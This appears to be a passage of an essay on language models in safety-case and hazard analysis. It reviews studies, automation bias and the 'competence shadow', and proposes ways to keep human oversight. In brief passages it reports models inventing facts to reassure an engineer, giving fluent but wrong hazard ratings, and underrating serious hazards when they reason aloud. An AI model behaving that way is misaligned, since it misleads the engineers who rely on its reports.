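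The approach should therefore work best for familiar technology. Engineers have long tested brakes and broadly agree on what the results show, so a reviewer could let software assemble much of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that machine learning still lacks theories that would let anyone infer behaviour in service from test results with enough confidence. Working out such a theory for the taxiing aircraft's neural network is most of the thinking behind its safety case, and somebody still has to do it.

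## What do studies show about automated safety analysis and the people who use it?

Most studies examine only whether software can do some of the thinking in a safety analysis, not what happens to the people who rely on it. Good results don't show how the software affects them, because it could write an excellent hazard log that nobody reads properly. A mediocre tool might even make engineers think harder by giving them mistakes to challenge.

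### Reproducing what people wrote

In 2025 Graydon and Lehman looked for research to support the enthusiasm for using large language models on safety cases. They found 14 works. Seven used models to generate arguments, six to propose defeaters and four to turn parts of an argument into formal logic; some did more than one of these. Only eight described a study of whether the method worked.

Four works tested models on notation, for instance by asking how many kinds of element a diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and a model can reproduce the rules of Goal Structuring Notation without being able to assess whether an aircraft's brakes are good enough. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce part of an argument, or a list of defeaters, that people had already written. Others compared models or prompts, usually by measuring how closely the output matched a version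 written by people.

Graydon and Lehman consider reproducing an expert's work to be weak evidence of a model's ability. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have been repeating text from its training data. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what real aircraft certification requires. Nobody had shown that the original arguments were good, so a model would score full marks for reproducing a poor one and might lose marks for raising a better doubt than the human author did. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any industry.

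*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind, now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about the system, and asked for defeaters, or reasons why the claim might be wrong. They compared its answers with 103 defeaters that people had written for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and 20 for a small drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

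The drone example is some evidence that the results don't depend on the model having seen the argument in training, though the drone argument has only six claims. The team had written it recently, so the model had probably not seen it, and the results were similar for both systems.

The model tended to miss doubts about unstated assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts questioned whether that was the right signal to monitor, but this doubt was missing from the model's output. The model did produce five reasonable doubts about the drone that the team had overlooked, including one about interference from attacking birds. It also produced redundant and far-fetched doubts, such as budget constraints. *CoDefeater* doesn't report how many, so we can't tell how much an engineer would have to read to find the five useful ones.

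Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared whole arguments generated by GPT-4o with arguments written by people. They had 217 generated arguments but only seven comparable human ones. By their measure, the generated arguments recovered 99% of the human statements in one collection and 75% in the other. The links between statements matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. They conclude that the model reproduces content more reliably than structure.

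The content scores are less impressive than they look, because the published method pairs human statements with generated ones without requiring a minimum similarity. A model can therefore score well just by writing enough statements. In the first collection, GPT-4o wrote about 16 statements per argument and people wrote about 12. In the second, it wrote about 17, or 71% of the 24 that people wrote. These ratios alone would produce scores close to the reported ones. The average similarity of the texts was only 0.04 in the first collection and 0.11 in the second, out of 1. The scores for links depend on the same pairing, so they are doubtful too.

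### Translating claims into logic

Software can check an argument's logic only if somebody first translates the claims into a formal language. Bloomfield tested Google's Gemini Pro on this task by giving it 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases and asking it to reduce each to a subject, a verb and an object. The model then turned each result back into English for comparison with the original.

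Of the 285 claims, 101 were direct matches and 148 had small differences that preserved the meaning. The other 36, about 13%, had lost or changed their meaning. That rate is high for an argument that depends on every claim. If such errors were independent, an argument with 20 claims would have only a 7% chance of containing none.

The model often dropped qualifications, such as a clause stating that something was necessary to support safe operations. This was partly because the format had only a subject, a verb and an object, which left no room for such a clause. A richer format might preserve more qualifications.

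The check can also miss errors, so 13% may be too low. One "claim" was only a heading, "Threat assessment by system architecture", and the model had to supply a verb. If it wrote that the assessment was adequate, when the document meant only that it had been done, the translation back into English could repeat the mistake. This was an exploratory trial of one model in early 2025, and current models may do much better. Bloomfield also thinks the failures can be useful, because a claim that is hard to translate may be badly written and need an engineer's attention.

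Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters two models had missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. They tag the fish in one catch and see how many reappear in the next. If one model lists n₁ defeaters, the other lists n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The full lists suggested a total of about 70. Bloomfield does not regard this number as meaningful. It is probably too low, because the formula assumes the lists are independent, and the overlap that comes from the models' similar training raises m and lowers the estimate.

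### Which doubts are worth pursuing?

Someone has to sort a long list of defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument), and experts may disagree about which are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed 171 defeaters that a language model had generated for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated what the problem was, where it lay in the argument, and why it mattered.

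Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement between two experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, with the lowest for the explanations of why the cruise-control doubts mattered. The experts gave the same score to 42 of these 75 explanations, or 56%, but each gave the top score to at least two-thirds of them, so chance alone would produce 57% agreement. Both experts thought most of the explanations were good, but they disagreed about which were weak. That disagreement would be a problem for a team that had 75 doubts and time to investigate only ten.

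The team then trained software to score defeaters, using those the experts had agreed on. Its scores were more consistent with individual experts' scores than the experts' scores were with each other. But the training examples were probably the easier ones, and a defeater can be specific and well explained without being important.

Yu and colleagues had four models review whole safety arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. All four models are now old, so the ranking is of little practical use. A review could also score well on all three criteria and still miss a flaw that would cause an accident. Some reviews described problems that did not exist or were too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues still want people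 to refine them.

Yu and colleagues note that human reviewers may have to search hundreds of pages for a safety case's argument, and can end up commenting on its presentation instead of its reasoning. A model that read every page could help, even if its judgement were no better than theirs.

### Finding and rating hazards

Researchers have studied hazard analysis more than safety cases. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering, and 14 of them concerned safety cases or defeaters. Twenty-six of the 90 were discussion papers without a full implementation, and another 38 relied mainly on prompting. The models quickly produced useful candidates, but missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, relied on unstated assumptions and suggested weak safety measures.

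Most of the studies started from a fixed description of a system, so they tested whether a model could write a safety analysis but not whether it could correctly revise one after the system changed. Dynamic safety cases require such revisions, and there is much less evidence that models can make them.

The most substantial recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for real car projects. All concern one malfunction, in which the car drives or accelerates when it shouldn't, in different traffic, weather and road layouts. The paper reports results for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases set aside for testing. The models were given three worked examples before each case.

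The models usually identified the people at risk but were much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm. The best average score for matching the engineers' chain of events was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (1.8 on the original scale of 1 to 5). Another language model gave these scores, which agreed closely with experts' scores on a sample of 180 outputs. Wu and colleagues call the models' descriptions plausible, but a plausible description of the wrong chain of events could lead engineers to protect against the wrong thing.

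The models also had to rate the risk. Under the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers judge how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A lookup table turns these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level is QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, and the rest run from A to D, the strictest. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. The ratings of how easily people could avoid harm were especially poor.

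Asking the models to write out their reasoning first had a worrying effect:

| | Examples only | Examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at levels A to C that the models rated QM | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| Cases at level C that the models rated QM | 10.8% | 39.2% |
| Correct safety levels, GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| Correct safety levels, Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 53.3% |

The first two rows combine all nine models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they were nearly four times as likely to give the lowest rating, QM, to an event that the engineers had placed at level C, the highest in the collection. Yet Qwen's accuracy more than doubled, probably because many of the correct answers were QM and it chose QM more often. A company that picked its tool by overall accuracy could therefore get one that underrates serious hazards. The longer explanations might also make wrong ratings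 more persuasive, though Wu and colleagues did not test this on readers.

These results come from short prompts about one malfunction. They don't show how a newer model would perform with access to a project's design documents and past analyses. *SAFARI* also reports no score for people doing the same task from scratch. Two engineers reviewed each existing analysis and agreed about 90% of the time, but checking a rating is easier than producing one. An engineer from another company, given the same brief description, might also disagree with many of the reference ratings.

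### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models share experts' judgement when no answer key exists. Models had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, both written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

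Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs about which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

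The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Even the 60% could be partly luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, at least one would reach about 60% roughly half the time. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort, and it also improved when it scored one proposal at a time, which counts somewhat against luck.

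Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

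The lowest-scoring model agreed with the researchers about 41% of the time, though with so few pairs, its taste may not be worse than random. No model came close to the 77% estimated for people, but Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and the models in *TASTE* both had too little to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, since a safety-case reviewer may have weeks and can ask for the test reports.

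Judging a research proposal is like judging a safety case in that both require an opinion about whether the reasoning is good enough, and experts can disagree. But a proposal describes work nobody has done yet, and its value depends partly on how interesting the answer would be, whereas a safety case describes a particular system and refers to evidence a reviewer can check. The reviewer also has to decide whether one argument is good enough to accept, rather than which of two is better. A model that is bad at predicting researchers' preferences could therefore still notice gaps in a safety case's evidence, such as every flight test having taken place on a dry runway.

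*TASTE* is most relevant to the parts of a safety case that are hardest to check, such as whether a list of hazards looks complete or whether the evidence is strong enough. Its results also suggest that a model that excels at other work may not judge these well, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

### What happens to the people?

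Controlled studies of safety engineers working with AI appear to be scarce. Graydon and Lehman called for experiments on how well people supervise a model's safety arguments. They listed 14 questions, including whether engineers would still notice evidence against a claim and seek more evidence when they needed it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues' later review found that there was still too little evidence that many of the more elaborate systems were useful to experts. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites the closest available evidence, which is research on automation bias from fields such as medicine and national security.

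In the classic experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the computer also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

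Students in a laboratory have little to lose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work. The effect also appears in medicine, but is smaller. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 systematic review of automation bias in healthcare found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. Correct advice usually helped, so the software's overall effect depends on how often it is right.

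*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives more reason for caution about the laboratory figures. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. This suggests that some of the effect comes from people with no reason to check the advice. But this count ignores the studies' size and quality, and a small study can easily miss a real bias.

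Safety engineers have expertise and a strong reason to care, which should protect them to some extent. But an engineer who approves routine updates lacks the quick feedback of a doctor, who often finds out within days that a diagnosis was wrong. The studies of experts therefore give some reason for optimism about engineers who carefully review one safety case, but less about engineers who approve hundreds of updates a month.

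A large field experiment shows that AI can improve professionals' work on some tasks and harm it on another. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than consultants without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Another task required consultants to combine spreadsheet data with interview notes to advise a company about its brands. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

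The researchers chose the second task because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, so the drop of about 19 percentage points is not an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants. Current models might well solve that task. The experiment does show that trained professionals can follow a fluent wrong answer when the evidence against it is in front of them. A reviewer with a generated safety argument and a folder of test reports is in a similar position. However, the consultants were working on a fictional business problem, where a mistake could not have killed anyone.

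Neither kind of experiment measures whether people lose skill over months. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

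A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and critics pointed out that the number of examinations had risen sharply, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Other trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so something besides lost skill may have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

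Spotting a growth on a moving image also differs from reviewing an argument because it depends on quick visual attention. The study is a reason to test engineers' unaided judgement after they have used automated tools for some time, but its 6-point fall is not a basis for predicting the result.

### Do safety cases written by people work?

All these comparisons treat human work as the standard, yet there is little evidence that human-written safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no serious research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main review they cite relies on existing literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. They write that reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

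There are good reasons for the gap. Companies rarely publish safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Even if one did, comparing the two projects would show little about accidents that occur once in a million operations. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities have the same problem. They think safety cases very likely have some effect, if only because the money spent on them could have paid for something else, but they don't conclude that safety cases fail.

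Habli and colleagues recommend comparing rival explanations of how a safety case might help. One is that it organises information better than the alternatives, and another is that the manual work makes engineers understand their system. They suggest that watching engineers at work could reveal that much of the benefit comes from this manual work, which researchers often treat as a weakness to remove.

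The interpretation of any study of automated output depends on whether safety cases improve safety, and how. If a safety case helps mainly by organising information, a model that produces the same document in a tenth of the time is a clear improvement. If it helps mainly because people have to work through the hazards, an identical document from a model could be worth much less. And if human-written safety cases do little for safety, a model that matches them has met a low standard.

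## How can people keep the judgement while machines do the updating?

If engineers come to understand a system by working through its hazards, a company that automates its safety case must decide which of that work to leave to them, and in what order. An engineer who reads an AI's list of hazards before thinking about the system may not notice what is missing from it. In *The Competence Shadow*, Umair Siddique, an independent researcher, tries to calculate how much this matters.

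The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of a reviewer's thinking by an AI's analysis. Siddique describes four causes:

- Framing: the AI's list sets the categories in which the reviewer thinks. For a robot that looks after elderly people at home, an AI might list mechanical faults and collisions, and the reviewer might never consider a user with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warnings.
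- Attention: checking the items on a list is a bounded job with visible progress, whereas looking for missing ones is open-ended, so reviewers mostly check.
- Self-doubt: a reviewer who thinks of a hazard that the AI didn't list may decide it can't be important.
- Time pressure: managers who see an AI draft an analysis in minutes shorten the schedule. The loss of quality doesn't show in the finished document, so they may shorten it again.

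### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four ways to divide safety analysis between people and AI. In "AI first", which Siddique calls the default in current research, the AI writes an analysis and people review it. In "independent analyses", people and the AI work without seeing each other's results, which a lead analyst then combines. In "clerical AI", people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards. In "human first", a person completes an analysis and the AI then looks for gaps in it.

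The measure of quality, Q, is the share of all safety issues that the final analysis identifies. For AI first with one reviewer, the formula is:

Q = a + (1 − a) × s × t × h

Here a is the share of issues the AI finds, and h is the share a person finds when working alone with enough time. The shadow factor s combines framing, attention and self-doubt, and the time factor t is the fraction of the normal time the reviewer gets.

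Siddique sets a at 0.65 and h at 0.85. Framing leaves 0.8 of the possible failures in view, the reviewer spends 0.3 of the effort looking for new ones, and keeps 0.7 of those that the AI didn't list. Multiplying these gives s = 0.168. Managers cut a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours, so t is 0.6. The result is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

Out of 100 issues, the AI finds 65 and the reviewer adds only three of the 35 it missed. The same reviewer working alone would have found 85.

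Siddique's results for the other arrangements are 0.88 for independent analyses, 0.84 for clerical AI and 0.90 for human first. All of these depend on inputs that Siddique assumed because they seemed plausible given research on automation bias. Nobody has measured those inputs in safety engineering.

### Checking the model

By this measure, AI first does no harm if the AI is good enough on its own. Siddique puts the necessary detection rate at 0.74, but the formula for it gives about 0.84:

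h(1 − st) / (1 − sth) = 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143 = 0.836

Putting 0.74 back into the original formula gives 0.76, well below the 0.85 for a person alone, which confirms the error. On Siddique's assumptions, the AI therefore has to be almost as good as the person before it can safely go first.

The 0.88 for independent analyses comes from three human analysts and an AI, but the baseline is one person. With one analyst and the AI, the formula gives 0.84, slightly less than for a person alone, which can't be right because the combined list contains everything the person found. This happens because Siddique subtracts 0.12 here for issues that people and the AI all miss, but doesn't subtract it from the baseline. If we subtract it from the baseline too, a person alone scores about 0.78, and adding the AI raises this to 0.84. Three people would score about 0.88 with or without the AI, so the published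 advantage comes from the extra people.

The 0.90 for human first leaves out time pressure, although Siddique writes that time pressure applies to the engineer's initial analysis. If the engineer gets 85% of the normal time, the result falls to 0.81. At 60%, the time Siddique assumes for AI first, it falls to 0.67, which is no better than AI first. Human first beats AI first only if the engineer keeps more than about 63% of the normal time, and it beats an engineer working alone only above about 92%.

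| Arrangement | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.68, one reviewer | 0.73 with three reviewers |
| Independent analyses | 0.88, three analysts | 0.84 with one analyst |
| Clerical AI | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Human first | 0.90, no time pressure | 0.81 with 85% of the time, 0.67 with 60% |

The 0.73 figure is probably too high, because the formula treats the three reviewers as independent even though they have all read the same list.

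The model's inputs matter more than these corrections. Most of the loss in the AI-first case comes from reduced attention, which lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.72. Siddique assumes that someone who puts in 30% of the search effort finds 30% as much. But people usually find the obvious hazards early in a search, so the real loss may be smaller. The model also weights fatal and trivial hazards equally, and does not penalise false entries in the AI's list.

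*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes the opposite view, treating the misses of a person and an AI as independent. A person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% would then together miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. It also cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The two papers differ mainly over whether the AI's output changes what the person looks for. Independence is hard to defend if the person starts from the AI's list. It is a reasonable approximation if the person finishes before seeing the output, though people and AI may still share blind spots.

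Siddique's percentages and the ranking of the last three arrangements are therefore too weak to use for planning. The warning about the AI-first arrangement still holds, as long as the AI misses much more than a person does and reading its list makes people search less. The advice to protect engineers' time also holds, and in this model protecting it can matter more than the choice of arrangement.

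Siddique goes too far in claiming that the effect depends entirely on how people use the tool and not on how capable it is, because the formula includes a capability threshold. An AI that found 95% of issues would easily exceed that threshold. The reviewer would then add less than half a percentage point, and the high score would not show whether anyone at the company understood the system.

### Thinking before asking

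A company can protect some of that understanding by having an engineer write and save a list of what could go wrong before opening any AI output. The engineer can then use the AI to challenge the list. This approach works well with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Siddique cites a tool that suggests further causes for a tree a person has started.

Torin Viger of the University of Toronto, Simon Diemert of the company Critical Systems Labs and their colleagues have tried something similar with safety cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes how their language model proposes defeaters, which engineers treat as questions to investigate. One of the slides shows why this is safer than asking for reassurance. An engineer asks whether a vehicle's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model replies that it is, thanks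 to infrared sensors that the vehicle doesn't have. If the engineer asks for doubts instead, an invented fact is more likely to create a false doubt than false confidence.

Eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases and adopted about 32% of the generated defeaters. They found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. People alone contributed about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone about 30%, so each found things that the other missed. This is encouraging for the human-first approach, but the reported results include no comparison with an AI-first approach, and a count of defeaters doesn't show how many mattered.

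Three reviewers also assessed the 171 defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues later reanalysed, and judged about 5% to be beyond repair. Viger argues that such errors lead to excessive caution and do not endanger safety. This somewhat understates the risk, because checking false doubts leaves engineers less time for real ones.

A less demanding approach is to let the AI do its analysis first but have it invite disagreement. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool instructed to stop after each section and ask the engineer what to add, remove or expand. The tool also names areas where it may have missed hazards. This might reduce self-doubt, since the engineer has explicit permission to disagree. It probably does less to counter the AI's framing, because the AI chooses which areas to name.

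Diemert and colleagues also propose using language models for change impact analysis. Engineers give the model some background and describe the update, and it lists the affected parts of the safety case with reasons. People then make the edits. In early tests, this worked for tightly constrained updates, such as replacing every instance of one pattern of argument with another. Retraining a neural network is a much less constrained update, and the language model could leave out an important claim. An engineer who has already marked the parts they expect to change can compare them with the model's list.

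### Records and limits

Readers can't tell from a finished safety case who did the thinking behind it. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even if one came from careful human analysis and the other from an AI whose entries somebody accepted. Ikhwantri and Marijan also warn that generated safety cases could be hard to distinguish from human-written ones. Companies therefore need to record where each claim came from when a person or program writes it.

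*Soei* (2026) proposes such a record for AI agents that write software. It would show which agent, session and model produced each version, on whose instruction, and whether the evidence is newer than the change. In the work behind the proposal, having a person present did not ensure verification, since every recorded session had a human at the end but about one in four of those that changed code still ended unverified.

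*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking what authority people have delegated to the software, which assumptions have changed, what remains unknown and which events have invalidated a claim. In a safety case, this would extend the record to the decisions around the argument. The order of events is also worth recording, because a time stamp can show that an engineer saved a list of hazards before opening the AI's list, though it can't show how hard the engineer thought about the hazards.

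Siddique suggests that independent assessors ask which arrangement produced each analysis, whether the AI was good enough if it went first, and where the safety claims came from. The second question may have no answer. Siddique also argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a list of hazards is complete, and without a complete list nobody can calculate what share of the hazards an AI finds. An assessor could test the AI on old systems whose accidents have since revealed the missing hazards, as long as the AI didn't learn about those accidents in training.

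A company should also limit what software may edit on its own. A sensible rule would let software reduce confidence in a claim but require a person to restore it. The software could mark a claim as doubtful, suspend a release or create an inspection task. Only a person could loosen a threshold, dismiss a defeater or change a claim from red to green. This rule would sometimes stop a safe system, but a software error would rarely make the argument look stronger than it is. It would also stop software from silently deleting a failed branch, which was one of the early proposals for dynamic safety cases.

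Software also needs a rule for missing evidence. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) describes a release checkpoint that waits a set time for up-to-date evidence. If none arrives, the result is "inconclusive", and the company's policy either blocks the change or lets it through as a recorded exception. For a system that can kill people, the default should be to block the change. Exceptions should expire, because renewing the same one every month changes the company's safety policy without anyone deciding to change it.

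### Testing the people who approve

A named person has to accept the residual risk, and that person needs to see what remains unresolved. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until people have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A duty holder could sign the list of accepted doubts and an estimate of the total risk. They could also write a sentence explaining what would make them withdraw approval, which is harder to do without understanding the system than ticking a box.

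A signature means little if the person signing can't refuse. An older UK government procedure for defence projects distinguishes regulators with a "red card", who can prevent an activity, from safety authorities without one. A company could give its independent reviewer the same power and make sure the reviewer doesn't lose a bonus for using it.

Two further measures are proposals that have not been tried on safety cases. One is a periodic review from scratch, in which a small team would receive the system's description and operating records, but not the existing argument, and write its own list of hazards. The team would then compare its list with the one in the existing safety case. This could reveal a hazard that was still missing after hundreds of correct small updates. The team should include people who operate or repair the system, since they are the most likely to know about new habits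 and ageing parts.

Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that test whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would fail the first test. A manager could put the errors in a copy of the safety case, or in a proposed update that software will block before release. Some should be omissions, such as a missing hazard.

However, a few seeded errors can't show that a reviewer is good. Someone who catches only 55% of errors would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Punishing reviewers for missing planted errors would teach them to hunt for those errors, so the test is better used to find out whether the workload leaves enough time to read.

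A company that relies on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes is claiming that they can, and that claim can go out of date like any other. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to keep such claims current. They use two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine whether a design helps people anticipate what will happen and stay in control across various scenarios. Assessors record the context in which their conclusions hold, then repeat the process at planned points and whenever there are signs that an assumption has failed.

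Post and colleagues developed this for people who work with advanced automation in general, but it would suit the reviewers of a dynamic safety case. Suppose reviewers were tested when the tool was new and could explain 18 of 20 updates. A year later, the tool produces five times as many updates and two of the original engineers have left. The old result no longer supports the claim that people understand what they approve. A sudden fall in the time spent on each approval would be a good reason to repeat the test early.

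Diemert and colleagues suggest analysing the use of language models with a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The event might be that nobody notices an affected claim. A person's own list would be a barrier before the event, and a restriction on the first month of operation would limit the harm after it. This is useful because human review of the output becomes one barrier among several, with its own probability of failure.

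### One update to the taxiing aircraft

The process and numbers in this example are hypothetical. Monitoring has shown that runway markings are hidden more often than assumed in the safety case, so the manufacturer retrains the aircraft's perception network on images of worn paint.

| Stage | Runs automatically | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| First look | Software detects the new version, marks claims that rely on tests of the old network as doubtful, and blocks release | What could get worse, in writing, before opening any AI output |
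| Challenge | A language model suggests affected claims and further doubts | Which doubts to pursue, and why to dismiss the others |
| Testing | Software runs the simulations and reports each combination of light and weather separately | The pass marks, before seeing results, and whether the simulator is realistic enough |
| Revision | Software drafts new version numbers, references and risk estimates | Whether the evidence supports each claim |
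| Approval | Software checks that every doubt has an answer and that tests of the network used the new version | Whether to accept the total residual risk, restrict the aircraft or refuse |
| Service | Software counts demands on perception failover and its failures separately, and suspends use of the network after a breach | Whether to resume |

Before looking at any AI output, an engineer writes that a network trained on worn paint might give confident estimates in places where the old one would have disengaged. In simulation, the new network keeps the aircraft within 2 metres of the centre line more often than the old one. But when the line is completely hidden, perception failover takes 1.5 seconds to disengage the network, up from 0.8 seconds. The pass mark is 2 seconds, so every check passes.

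At 25 knots, the aircraft travels about 9 metres in the extra 0.7 seconds. If its heading is five degrees off the runway's, it ends up about 0.8 metres further from the centre line before failover acts. The engineer remembers that all the braking tests began closer to the line than the aircraft would now be, so they no longer support the claim that emergency braking will keep it on a wet runway. The software didn't flag the tests, because the brakes haven't changed.

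In the old tests, there were several metres to spare on a dry runway. The duty holder therefore approves the new network for dry runways and has pilots steer by hand on wet ones until engineers have repeated the braking tests. Keeping the old network and repainting the runway would also have been reasonable.

The engineer can now attach the starting distance to the braking tests as a condition, so that software checks it after every later update. A person had to notice the connection before software could check it. The engineer should still write a new list next time, because the next problem may involve something nobody has turned into a condition.

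### Cost, and signatures that mean nothing

All this takes time that companies hoped to save. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* notes that hazard analysis already needs expert workshops and several rounds of review, which become a bottleneck as systems grow more complex. Asking three analysts to work independently roughly triples the work in that stage. *Accountable partial understanding* adds that systems which rewrite their own code or workflows may change too quickly for people to maintain the safety case by hand.

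Siddique advises choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project, which makes the workload more manageable. Suppose a company reviews 200 updates a month and spends 15 minutes on each, or 50 hours altogether. If 190 are clerical and software can handle them, reviewers can spend five hours on each of the other ten. The company saves no labour, but its reviewers have time to think properly about updates such as a retrained network.

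The sorting then becomes a safety decision. If 3% of the 190 "clerical" updates affect a safety claim, about six important updates a month go unread. A person should write the sorting rules and check a random sample of the updates the software handles alone. Siddique's formula for clerical AI accounts for a similar error. If sorting mistakes become five times as common, the score falls from 0.84 to about 0.79.

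Any of these measures can become a formality. An engineer in a hurry can write three obvious hazards before opening the AI's list, or ask another AI for them. A duty holder can paste in a generated explanation of the risk. An approver who never refuses an update may be careless or may have received only good ones, and seeded errors are one of the few ways to tell which. Training can help, and *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) recommends it along with practices for validating the software's output, but it won't help an engineer who has only two minutes for each approval.

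Regulators have given companies little help with this. The organisers of ORCAS 2026, a September workshop on over-reliance on AI in safety-critical work, note that the EU AI Act requires meaningful human oversight but that guidance on the risks of reliance is limited. A regulator could start by asking the person who signed a safety case to explain, without using the software, the largest remaining risk and the evidence that would make them stop the system. The meeting might take an hour, and anyone expecting it would have a reason to read the safety case before signing.
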